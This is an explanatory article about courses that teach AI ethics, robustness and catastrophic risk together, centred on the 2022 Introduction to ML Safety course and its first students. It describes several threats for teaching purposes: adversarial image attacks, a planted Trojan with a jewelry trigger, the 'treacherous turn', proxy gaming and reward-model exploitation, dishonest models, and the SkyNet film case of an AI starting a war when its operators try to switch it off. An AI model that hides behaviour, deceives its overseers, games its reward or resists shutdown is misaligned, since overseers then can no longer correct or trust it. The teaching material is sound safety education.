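# Courses and Textbooks That Teach AI Ethics, Robustness and Catastrophic Risk Together

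## The three subjects and how they were taught apart before 2022

Most teaching about artificial intelligence (AI) covers how to make systems work, but a smaller part covers three subjects concerned with what can go wrong. AI ethics is the study of what AI systems and their makers ought to do, including fairness, privacy, accountability and effects on society. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs are unusual, extreme or chosen by an attacker. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from AI. It includes existential risk, the chance of harm that would permanently end or cripple humanity's future. Since 2022, a few courses and textbooks have combined all three subjects in one curriculum. Before then, students mostly studied them separately, and many could study catastrophic risk only outside the regular university timetable.

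### One classroom example of each

A common example in ethics teaching is a biased screening tool. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017), a set of case studies for instructors, describes software that estimates whether a person up for parole will reoffend. One widely used program wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly marked white defendants as low-risk twice as often as black defendants. Suppose that 100 people in each group would not reoffend. If the program flags 20 of the white group, it flags 40 of the black group. Comparing error rates is one common test of fairness, meaning whether a system treats people or groups justly. The bias can arise without anyone programming it in, because the training data record a history of unequal treatment and the software carries that pattern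 into its predictions. Courses often group such cases with privacy breaches, misinformation and fraud as present harms, the damage that AI systems already do.

The usual example for robustness is an image altered to fool a classifier. In a 2014 demonstration, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues took a photograph of a panda that a neural network labelled correctly. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now labelled it a gibbon. That mistake is harmless, but the same method could be dangerous if the image were a road sign and the classifier were steering a car.

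Burton and colleagues' case study on catastrophic risk uses the film *Terminator 2*, in which the American military hands its strategic defences to a learning system called SkyNet. The system's abilities grow so fast that its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Students discuss whether it was rational to deploy SkyNet, given its perfect operating record, and what constraints could have ruled out the solution it found. Burton and colleagues attribute the problem more to the power people gave SkyNet than to its intelligence, because its makers could not anticipate how it would act in untested circumstances. They compare SkyNet with the automated trading systems that reacted to one another and lost billions of dollars in the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015. Loss of control is only one kind of catastrophic risk. Hendrycks (2025), in *Introduction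 to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, adds malicious use, accidents and competitive racing between developers.

The SkyNet case raises two easily confused questions. One is how programmers should behave, which is a matter of professional ethics. The other is how to build moral knowledge or moral constraints into the system, which researchers call machine ethics. Alignment has a different aim, which is to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good.

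### Ethics: the last chapter, or a course of its own

Many computer science students first encountered AI ethics near the end of a general textbook. The most widely used was Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. By 2019, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries used it, according to the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible*. The first edition, from 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls that it pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

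The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2010) had a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI, which took up about six of more than 1,000 pages of main text. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, described how much space each risk received. Five risks got a paragraph or two each: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of being unique, undesirable uses of AI, and lost accountability. The possible end of the human race got three and a half pages, which covered three ways a system could go wrong. It could misread the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. It could have the wrong objective. For example, a system told to minimize human suffering might conclude that the surest way is to have no humans.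 Or its learning could lead it into behavior that nobody intended.

Russell and Norvig (2021) expanded their coverage of ethics in the fourth edition and changed its balance, adding material on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI. The closing chapter on philosophy now has "Ethics, and Safety" in its title. Its ethics section runs to about 19 pages in the global edition, which is about three times as long as its predecessor but still under 2 percent of the book. The first chapter has a further three pages on risks and benefits.

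Other general textbooks were organized the same way. David Poole and Alan Mackworth covered social and ethical consequences in *Retrospect and Prospect*, the final chapter of their AI textbook's second edition, and warned that they could only "skim the surface".

Some instructors were unhappy with this. In *Blue Sky Ideas in Artificial Intelligence Education* (Eaton, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a collection of short proposals from early-career teachers, Joshua Eckroth complained that computer science courses too often treat ethics as a side concern, separate from the usual topics. He wanted it in every part of the syllabus. Rogelio Cardona-Rivera proposed that students on project courses submit an assessment of their project's effects on society with the project itself. Burton and colleagues asked less of busy instructors. They recommended one or more lectures on ethical issues, the main ethical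 theories and a case study, and said a single lecture could cover all of it if time was short.

The alternative was a stand-alone course. In 2017, Burton and colleagues could name only a few, among them Jerry Kaplan's at Stanford and Judy Goldsmith's at the University of Kentucky, which taught ethics through science fiction. The format has since become common, and such a course can deal entirely with present harms. The first module of Georgia Tech's *AI, Ethics, and Society* (2025), for example, covers fairness, bias, legality and data collection. But some courses crossed subject boundaries early on. Ito (2019) reported that the first part of an ethics and governance course he taught with the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain had left the class worried about both adversarial attacks and oversimplified notions of fairness.

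### Robustness: a technical specialty

Robustness was taught as a problem in machine learning or computer security. An undated catalogue entry for the City College of New York's *Adversarial AI* shows the typical scope. The course covers how a classifier can stay accurate when an adversary picks the inputs, what happens when the adversary has tampered with the training data, and what happens when the adversary chooses the questions analysts ask of a dataset. These topics concern measurable performance, and a student can finish such a course without discussing who might be harmed.

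Some courses connected the technical material to ethics. Dartmouth's *The Dark Side of AI/ML* treats manipulation, privacy leakage and unfairness as three kinds of vulnerability in the same models and covers countermeasures for each. Its course description does not mention catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophic risk: the reading group

Of the three subjects, catastrophic risk was the least established in universities. The instructor of a graduate course on alignment wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that they believed it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four times were in the previous six months.

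Before that, there was mainly AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online program that the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, started in 2021. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can act competently across a broad range of domains. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum and described how the program ran in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). The most recent cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants joined groups of four to six people with similar prior knowledge. Each week they read papers and blog posts, then met for an hour and a half to discuss them. Afterward, they spent several weeks on projects.

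The first half of the program covered reasons to worry about AGI. In week 2, for example, participants read the argument that an AGI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The second half covered proposed solutions: learning from human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and, in the last week of readings, governance. No week covered fairness, privacy or adversarial robustness. A few participants in the summer 2021 round found the readings abstract and philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning.

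BlueDot Impact, the organization that took on the program, counted 450 applications and 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. The format was still in use in the summer of 2026, when MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an eight-week version with no work outside the weekly meetings, as described in its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

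### What counts as a joint course

From here on, "joint course" means a course or textbook that assigns teaching time to ethics, to robustness and to catastrophic risk. A lecture, class session, chapter or assignment counts as teaching time, but an optional reading does not.

Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) came close to teaching the three subjects together. Chad DeChant taught it to computer science students who had already taken a technical AI course. Four sessions covered Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and four covered fairness and predictive policing. One session covered *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that deals in part with systems facing unfamiliar data. Another covered formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The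 papers on adversarial images appeared only in a list of additional resources after the final class. The course falls just short of the test above because no session took robustness as its own topic, though someone who counts formal verification as robustness could fairly date joint teaching to 2018.

Course titles are a poor guide to what students spend their time on, which only the schedule shows. "Safety" has an older meaning in safety engineering, where it refers to preventing accidents in complex technologies such as aircraft and chemical plants, and Stanford University's list of AI safety courses includes courses on navigation, robot autonomy and feedback control. Elsewhere the word refers almost entirely to catastrophic risk. Hazan, in *Teaching*, describes his 2023 Princeton seminar "AI Safety & Alignment" as covering AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory,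 and doesn't mention ethics. Fioretto's 2025 course on responsible AI opens with a class on safety and alignment before it turns to privacy and fairness, although "responsible" might suggest a course on present harms.

### Whether to join them

The technical case for teaching the subjects together is that some methods apply to more than one of them. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, a 2022 post introducing the first course in this history, gives several examples. Developers often train a model to earn high ratings from a second model, called a reward model. Training then favors any output that gets a high rating, including outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as an attacker searches for images that fool a classifier. Research on adversarial images is therefore relevant to alignment. Methods for monitoring a model for hazards also apply to more than one subject.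 An anomaly detector can catch an ordinary malfunction, and might also catch a system that has begun to act against its operators.

This argument connects robustness to catastrophic risk more closely than it connects either of them to ethics. The better argument for including ethics is that all three subjects have the same audience, the students who will build these systems. Eckroth's example was a planning program sold as finding the best route that sometimes does not. This is an engineering fault and also a risk that the buyer does not know about. In the same collection, Eaton and colleagues printed Mark Crowley's view that teaching students to give guarantees for their results is an ethical matter, because others will act on those results. The course announced in 2022 was meant for a narrower audience. Existing materials on existential risk were written for sympathetic readers, while this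 course was for machine learning researchers who might not be sympathetic.

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) recommended that universities train people in both AI safety engineering and AI ethics, but it listed these as separate recommendations. One reason to keep the subjects apart is that their evidence differs. Anyone can analyze the parole software's record, and a student can repeat the panda experiment on a laptop, but much of the case for catastrophic risk has rested on reasoning about systems that nobody had yet built. The instructor behind *About This Course* made a similar distinction, arguing that most present harms come directly from what people designed a system to do, while a more general and autonomous system could cause harm in areas its designers never thought to check. On this view, studying the second kind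 of harm takes skills that computer scientists have not spent years developing. The gap in evidence has since narrowed, and MAIA's reading group now includes evidence for misalignment.

The subjects also draw on different disciplines. Fairness soon involves law, economics and moral philosophy, and DeChant warned his computer science students to expect far more reading, writing and discussion than in most of the department's classes.

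The subjects also competed for attention and class time. Burton and colleagues open their case study on bias with a passage from the researcher Kate Crawford, who called worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination that machine learning systems were already producing. An instructor who accepts that view will not want to replace a week on fairness with a week on Bostrom. Even without this disagreement, a general AI course has little time to divide among the subjects. In spring 2026, one lecture near the end of such a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison covered bias and fairness, fake content, privacy and adversarial robustness, along with a review of search and optimization for the final exam.

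## 2022: how the Introduction to ML Safety course was organized

Introduction to ML Safety was a public online course on machine learning (ML) safety that Dan Hendrycks spent eight months developing for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he directs. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, AGI Safety Fundamentals was the best choice for students who wanted a conceptual overview, but no course yet introduced them to safety research that involves training and testing models. There was also no safety course in the usual university format of lectures, readings and assignments. Hendrycks's team thought this format would make the material easier for faculty to teach.

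The need to reach skeptics of existential risk affected the order of the material. Much of it came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for academics that divided the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards in a model), alignment and systemic safety (work on the surroundings of AI systems, such as cyberdefense). The paper left out a full discussion of existential risk because many academics would not have been receptive to it, according to *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote. The course kept the four problems. It previewed existential risk in the first lecture but left most of the discussion until the end, so students could learn how to attack an image classifier, for example, before deciding whether they believed the argument about existential risk.

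The description in the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* called for a solid background in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. It referred students without that background to courses at MIT, Michigan or New York University first. An eight-week online version in early 2023 required at least five hours a week, including about an hour of recorded lectures and an hour of discussion, according to *Skill up in ML for AI safety*. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* listed five to ten hours a week for the next run, that summer.

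### The lecture list

By the winter of 2022–23, the course's timetable, *Schedule*, had 23 lectures in seven units. "X-risk" is short for existential risk.

| Unit | Lectures | Coding assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; Optional Deep Learning Review | Deep learning |
| Safety Engineering | Risk Decomposition; Accident Models; Black Swans | None |
| Robustness | Adversarial Robustness; Black Swan Robustness | Adversarial robustness |
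| Monitoring | Anomaly Detection; Interpretable Uncertainty; Transparency; Trojans; Detecting Emergent Behavior | Anomaly detection; Trojans |
| Alignment | Honest Models; Power Aversion; Machine Ethics | Machine ethics |
| Systemic Safety | ML for Improved Decision-Making; ML for Cyberdefense; Cooperative AI | None |
| Additional Existential Risk Discussion | X-Risk Overview; Possible Existential Hazards; Safety-Capabilities Balance; Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans; Review and Conclusion | None |

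Most units also had written questions that tested students' understanding of the lectures. Systemic safety had no assignment of either kind. The final written assignment was a reflection in which students reviewed the course and evaluated the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

### The risk formula

The Risk Decomposition lecture contains the idea that connects the technical units. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide on which the course drew, write it as an equation:

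Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and in the equation the term covers both how common and how severe the danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. At a chemical plant, using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard. Building the plant far from any town reduces exposure, and giving the workers protective clothing reduces vulnerability.

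Three of the course's units each address one factor. Alignment reduces the hazard, since a model that pursues the wrong goals is itself dangerous. Monitoring reduces exposure, because operators who notice a problem early can avoid it. Robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three by changing the conditions in which people build and run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the scheme with the example of a wet floor. A warning sign corresponds to monitoring, because people who heed it walk around the puddle. Robustness is like being a young adult, who is less likely than an elderly person to break a hip after slipping. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor.

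Suppose a retailer uses one model to answer complaints and a second to approve the refunds the first proposes. The first model was trained on customers' ratings, so it sometimes proposes refunds customers aren't owed. It does this 1,000 times a year at $50 each, so the hazard is $50,000. An anomaly detector stops 60 percent of these proposals, so exposure is 0.4. The second model wrongly approves 10 percent of the bad proposals that reach it, so vulnerability is 0.1. The retailer loses $50,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = $2,000 a year.

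Halving any one factor halves the loss, to $1,000. The retailer could retrain the first model until it makes only 500 bad proposals, improve the detector until only 20 percent get through, or harden the second model until it approves only 5 percent. Doing all three would cut the loss to $250. A field therefore has reason to spread its effort, because when one factor becomes hard to reduce, the same proportional cut in another lowers the loss just as much.

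However, the multiplication only works if the factors are independent. Suppose the retailer got the 10 percent figure by testing the second model on a random sample of all the bad proposals, including those the detector would have stopped. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are well disguised and always get past both the detector and the second model. The other 900 are crude. The detector lets 300 of them through, but the second model would reject all 900. Both averages are still correct, since 400 proposals in 1,000 get past the detector and the second model would approve 100 in 1,000. But the retailer now pays 100 bad refunds instead of 40 and loses $5,000. If a better detector stops another 200 crude proposals, exposure falls by half but the loss stays the same. This kind of overlap is likely whenever an attacker, or a model under training, is searching for whatever gets past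 every check.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. They also give a longer version that divides the risk by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterward. The retailer can ask for its money back, but if people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then be, in the paper's terms, limitlessly great. The equation can't rank safety measures in that case, because dividing by zero gives no finite answer however small the other factors are.

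For such cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika count "nines of reliability" instead. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, while halving the chance of failure adds only about 0.3 of a nine. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent every year, the average wait would be 100 years, and one more nine would raise it to 1,000 years.

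In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry preferred to calculate risk as probability times severity, which is simpler than the course's formula. *Risk Decomposition*, a section of the textbook that followed in 2024, teaches both formulas.

The other two lectures on safety engineering explain why accidents are hard to predict from a formula. Accident Models starts with three methods engineers already use, all of which treat an accident as a chain of causes. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. The bow tie model puts a dangerous event in the middle, with measures that prevent it on one side and measures that limit the damage on the other. The Swiss cheese model treats each safeguard as a slice with holes in it, so an accident happens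 only when the holes line up.

The lecture then turns to STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the organization that runs it. The 737 MAX shows why an accident analysis should examine the organization as well as the faulty part. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with competitors and pressured inspectors, which led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

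Black Swans deals with extreme events that have no precedent. One more person in a room of a thousand can hardly change the average height, but a billionaire can raise the average wealth enormously, because wealth has a long tail. Where losses are distributed like wealth, a long record of small accidents is a poor guide to the largest one still to come.

### Robustness

The Adversarial Robustness lecture builds on the kind of attack that made a network label the panda a gibbon. That attack changed every pixel once. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. If a step moves the image too far from the original, the program brings it back within the limit.

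Adversarial training uses the attack as a defense. At each step, the program attacks the current version of the model and then trains it to give the correct label to the altered images. Formally, it looks for the model weights θ that minimize the average, over all training examples, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), for changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change allowed and L is the model's error. The attacker picks the worst δ for the current weights, and training then picks better weights for that δ.

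In 2022, the method sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Hendrycks reported in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* that even with it, no model was as robust as a person on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. The method also defends mainly against the kind of change the model saw in training, and real attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter, for example, can rotate the picture. The lecture therefore also covers unforeseen attacks and robustness certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer. In the coding assignment, students implemented several of these methods.

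Black Swan Robustness covers unusual conditions that nobody designed. A driverless car must recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but it must also ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are too many to collect in advance. Researchers respond with stress tests, simulated scenarios and training images altered in strange ways.

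### Monitoring

Monitoring had five lectures, more than any other technical unit. The first covers anomaly detection, in which a program scores each input by how unfamiliar it looks. The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer. A model trained on ten kinds of animal might be 97 percent confident for a typical dog but only 40 percent for a truck, so low confidence suggests an anomaly. This often fails because models can be confident about nonsense inputs. A method called outlier exposure improves on it by training the model to give low confidence on examples of unfamiliar images.

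The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

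A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector set to catch nearly all dangerous inputs also flags 5 percent of normal ones. Operators will get about 500 false alarms for each real one and may stop looking, which Hendrycks and colleagues call alarm fatigue. The course also teaches a more direct measure of this problem, the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95 percent of anomalies.

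Interpretable Uncertainty covers whether people can trust a model's stated confidence. When a calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Researchers test calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with how often its predictions were right. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence and gets 75 right, the gap is 15 percentage points. If it makes another 100 at 60 percent and gets 55 right, the gap is 5. The root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, which here is about 11 points. Dividing an overconfident model's raw scores by a constant often reduces this error without changing the model's accuracy, because its answers stay in the same order.

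Because calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful, the lecture distinguishes it from sharpness, which is how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 100 percent. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

The Transparency lecture covers tools for looking inside models, such as saliency maps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. It also warns students that many of these tools produce attractive pictures that reveal little about how models make predictions. The engineer who reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* was glad to find this caveat.

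A Trojan is hidden behavior planted in a model. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of people wearing a particular piece of jewelry to the training data for a building's face recognition system and labels them all as an authorized employee. The system works normally until the attacker arrives wearing the jewelry, and then it opens the door. Ordinary tests miss the Trojan because no tester would think to wear that jewelry.

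One way to find a Trojan is to search for its trigger. For each possible label, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. For a label without a trigger, the patch usually has to cover much of the image. If a tiny patch works for one label, it is probably the trigger, and researchers can then remove the parts of the network that respond to it. The method depends on knowing roughly what form the trigger takes.

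The course included Trojans mainly because of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its operators can no longer stop it. Trojans let students practice on a known case of hidden behavior, though this is only a partial substitute for the real problem. One criticism listed in Hendrycks's *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* is that real hidden behavior could be much more complicated than a switched label and might be hidden in a different way.

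The last monitoring lecture, Detecting Emergent Behavior, covers abilities and goals that developers did not plan. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that learned to do arithmetic as it became larger, without being specifically trained to. They also describe a boat-racing game in which a model earned a high score by going the wrong way, crashing into other boats and catching fire. This is called proxy gaming, because the score was meant to measure how well the model raced, and the model found a way to score highly without racing well. The detector suggested in the lecture compares the model's behavior with a trusted model's and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

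### Alignment, and machine ethics within it

The course defined alignment as reducing the hazards that come from models pursuing the wrong goals. This definition is broader than making a system do what its users intend, and it let Hendrycks include machine ethics.

Honest Models distinguishes truthfulness, which means that a model's output is true, from honesty, which means that the output matches what the model internally represents as true. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but wrong when it gives that answer. It would be dishonest if it had learned that the capital is Canberra but answered Sydney because the user seemed to expect it. Checking for honesty therefore requires examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers, for example by looking for patterns that separate statements it treats as true from those it treats as false.

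The preference for honesty also reflects a concern about side effects. A researcher can make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts, but this also makes it more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality and want safety researchers to avoid it, because greater capability can make a model more dangerous as well as safer. The unit's second lecture, Power Aversion, was to cover ways to discourage a model from gaining more power than its task requires.

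Machine Ethics begins with an introduction to moral theories and then considers how to build them into software. One technique is to learn values from comparisons. People read two scenarios and say which is more pleasant for the person involved. The model gives each scenario a number, U, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the judgments. A common formula for the chance that people prefer scenario A to scenario B is

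P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If A's number is 2 higher, the model expects about 88 percent of people to choose A.

The lecture used two tests that Hendrycks had helped to create. In ETHICS, a model judges short written situations by the standards of justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and common-sense morality. Jiminy Cricket uses text adventure games in which people have labelled the morality of possible actions. A player model trained only to score points may steal or kill to get them. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a second model that judges each action and makes the player less likely to choose immoral ones. The two tests measure different things, because a model that can identify the right action may not take it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a model to sociopaths, who are morally aware but may not behave accordingly.

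Because people disagree about moral theory, the lecture also covers a "moral parliament", in which delegates represent different theories and reach a decision together. Another idea, value clarification, is to build systems that can do moral philosophy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested starting with one that could score highly in a philosophy olympiad.

Hendrycks sets out several objections in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, including that ethics is too unsettled to hand over to a machine and that people would lose some of their moral autonomy if machines made such decisions. The parliament partly answers the first objection because no single theory wins outright. But somebody must still make the moral and political, rather than technical, choice of which theories get seats and how many. Some critics would rather train models on people's preferences, such as which of two summaries they like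 better. Hendrycks replies that people prefer smarter models, so this approach makes models more capable, and that such preferences may mean little if the world changes greatly.

In the coding assignment for this unit, students used transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make moral judgments.

### Systemic safety and existential risk

The three lectures on systemic safety are about using AI to better prepare the world for AI. ML for Improved Decision-Making covers forecasting tools for leaders in a crisis. ML for Cyberdefense covers programs that detect intruders and repair insecure code, partly because a careful developer's precautions achieve little if someone steals the model. Cooperative AI introduces game theory. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both do best by hunting the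 stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will settle for the hare. The lecture discusses possible ways to help AI systems reach the better outcome without making it easier for them to collude against people.

The final unit addresses existential risk directly. X-Risk Overview gives general arguments, and Possible Existential Hazards covers specific hazards, including AI weapons, highly persuasive AI and "value lock-in", in which one group's values become permanent. The team preferred to include too many possible failures rather than too few.

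Safety-Capabilities Balance teaches students to check whether a safety method makes models safer than they would have become anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as an example. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a higher AUROC may come entirely from greater general ability. They recommend that researchers report both measures, and show that some methods improve detection while accuracy barely changes.

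### How much ethics the course contained

Only one of the 23 lectures has ethics in its title, and it is about the morality of machines. *Schedule* lists no lectures or topics on fairness, privacy, accountability or the law. A student could finish the course without learning how to compare a program's error rates for black and white defendants. Fairness appears in Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda as one of the values a model might learn, and the ETHICS test includes questions of justice. Both involve teaching a model to recognize unfairness, which is a different skill from checking whether the model treats people unfairly.

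Safety-Capabilities Balance came closest to covering the duties of developers, since it advises researchers on which projects to pursue, but the duty there is to avoid speeding up dangerous capabilities. The course counts as a joint course because it devotes a full lecture, Machine Ethics, to what AI systems ought to do, but it covers very little of what most university ethics courses teach.

According to its announcement, the course excluded areas of safety research that did not yet have an empirical machine learning component, even if reasonable people thought they were valuable. That rule explains why the course had little room for purely theoretical work on alignment, but not why it left out fairness and privacy, which machine learning researchers often study empirically. A better explanation for that omission is in the 2021 agenda, where Hendrycks and colleagues said they strongly supported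 research on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics but set these areas aside "for purposes of scope", and defined ML safety with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events.

### What changed after the announcement

When the team announced the course, two lectures were still to come. Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans later replaced one of them, Risks from Human-AI Coevolution. The new lecture argues that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution because they vary, they pass on their traits to later versions, and some spread more than others. It concludes that if companies keep and copy the systems that compete best, selfish systems may spread even though nobody wants them to.

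Some units also got new names. Hazard Analysis became Safety Engineering, and Alignment later became Control. The change to Control was mostly in wording, since the Center for AI Safety still described the unit as reducing hazards from the ML system itself. Its syllabus for Control lists honesty, value learning, machine ethics and "intrasystem goals", which are smaller goals that a system sets itself while pursuing its main goal and that can displace it. Value learning had been part of the Machine Ethics lecture, and intrasystem goals had no separate lecture in the winter timetable.

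The other lecture still to come, Power Aversion, had slides but no recording that winter. When the online program ran again in summer 2023, the week on Control covered only honesty and machine ethics.

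## 2022 to 2023: the first students and the first criticisms

The first students to take Introduction to ML Safety were in ML Safety Scholars, a paid online program, mainly for undergraduates, that the Center for AI Safety ran in the summer of 2022. Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, later published a long report on it. More than 450 people applied and the Center admitted just over 100. Of those who started, 63 graduated and 41, or about 40 percent, dropped out.

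### Ten weeks, about two of them on safety

Applicants didn't need to know any machine learning, so the program began with two weeks on machine learning and three on deep learning, using public course materials from universities such as MIT and Michigan. Weeks six to eight were set aside for Introduction to ML Safety. But the deep learning material was so demanding that students fell behind, and Woodside estimated that they spent about two weeks on the safety course instead of three. An optional final project, planned for week nine, ran into a tenth week.

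Since anyone could study the same materials alone, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* promised support that self-study lacks, including office hours and set times for working together. Students completed programming and written assignments, and they summarized research papers and named a strength and a weakness of each. Separate "conceptual" readings included Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Woodside considered these readings important because the lectures didn't provide the same foundation. The weekly discussions were less successful. There weren't enough teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students were in online rooms where nobody else would talk.

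Graduates received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the stipends with a grant of up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students. Most graduates said they could not have taken part without the stipend, and five said it was their main reason for joining. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism and thought the stipend had probably increased it, although he also blamed his own reluctance to extend deadlines.

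Of the 41 who left, 13 gave personal, family or health reasons and 12 wanted to spend their time on other things. Eight found the work harder or slower than they expected, and another eight had plagiarized. Some gave more than one reason. The application form had asked whether students were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many assumed the hours were exaggerated. The odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times as high for women as for men, a rough estimate with an 80 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. Woodside wrote that he should have followed up more with students who were falling behind, especially women.

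### What the survey of graduates can show

All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey, because the Center required it before paying the stipend. Forty-four said the program had made them consider AI safety a more important problem, and one said a less important one. Sixty-two percent rated the deep learning part "very useful". Seventy-eight percent reported a workload of more than 20 hours a week, and 47 percent reported more than 30.

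Every graduate responded to the survey, but it didn't cover the people who left, and Woodside acknowledged that this biased the sample. The 44 who came to see safety as more important were 70 percent of graduates. Among everyone who started, the share could be anywhere from 42 percent, if none of the 41 dropouts would have agreed with them, to 82 percent, if all of them would have. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the program from that of whatever else students read or heard that summer.

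There is less evidence about what students learned than about their attitudes. Woodside says that students mostly did well on a final exam and that their answers suggested "some grasp" of the safety material, but he gives no scores. He reports opinions of the safety course as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether students learned more from the lectures on robustness than from the one on machine ethics. He planned another survey for the following spring to find out what graduates had gone on to do.

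The graduates were also a poor test of whether the course could win over skeptical graduate students in fields such as computer vision, because the Center advertised the program mostly through effective altruism groups and related forums. Ninety percent of graduates already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66 percent had read a book on AI safety. Their enthusiasm does show that the material could hold the attention of interested students.

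The Center did not run the program again. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a July 2023 analysis based on models built for the Center, compared it with other ways to spend money on students. The analysis measured benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", each roughly a year of work done now by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. It estimated 6.4 such years for ML Safety Scholars at a cost of $330,000, or 19 per million dollars. The estimates were 140 per million for a student group at a top university and 340 per million for undergraduate research stipends.

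These numbers depend heavily on guesses. For example, the model discounts research by 20 percent for each year of delay, so a year of work done ten years from now counts as only about 0.11 of a year. This discount, together with allowances for lower productivity early in a career and for people leaving the field, cut the program's estimated benefit from 340 research years to 6.4. The program's low rank is less sensitive to the discount, since most students in the other programs also wouldn't start research for years. According to the analysis, the program ranks low mainly because it was assumed to have little effect on what its students would later work on. That assumption is plausible for a group in which nine out of ten already knew about the subject, but the model doesn't measure what anyone learned.

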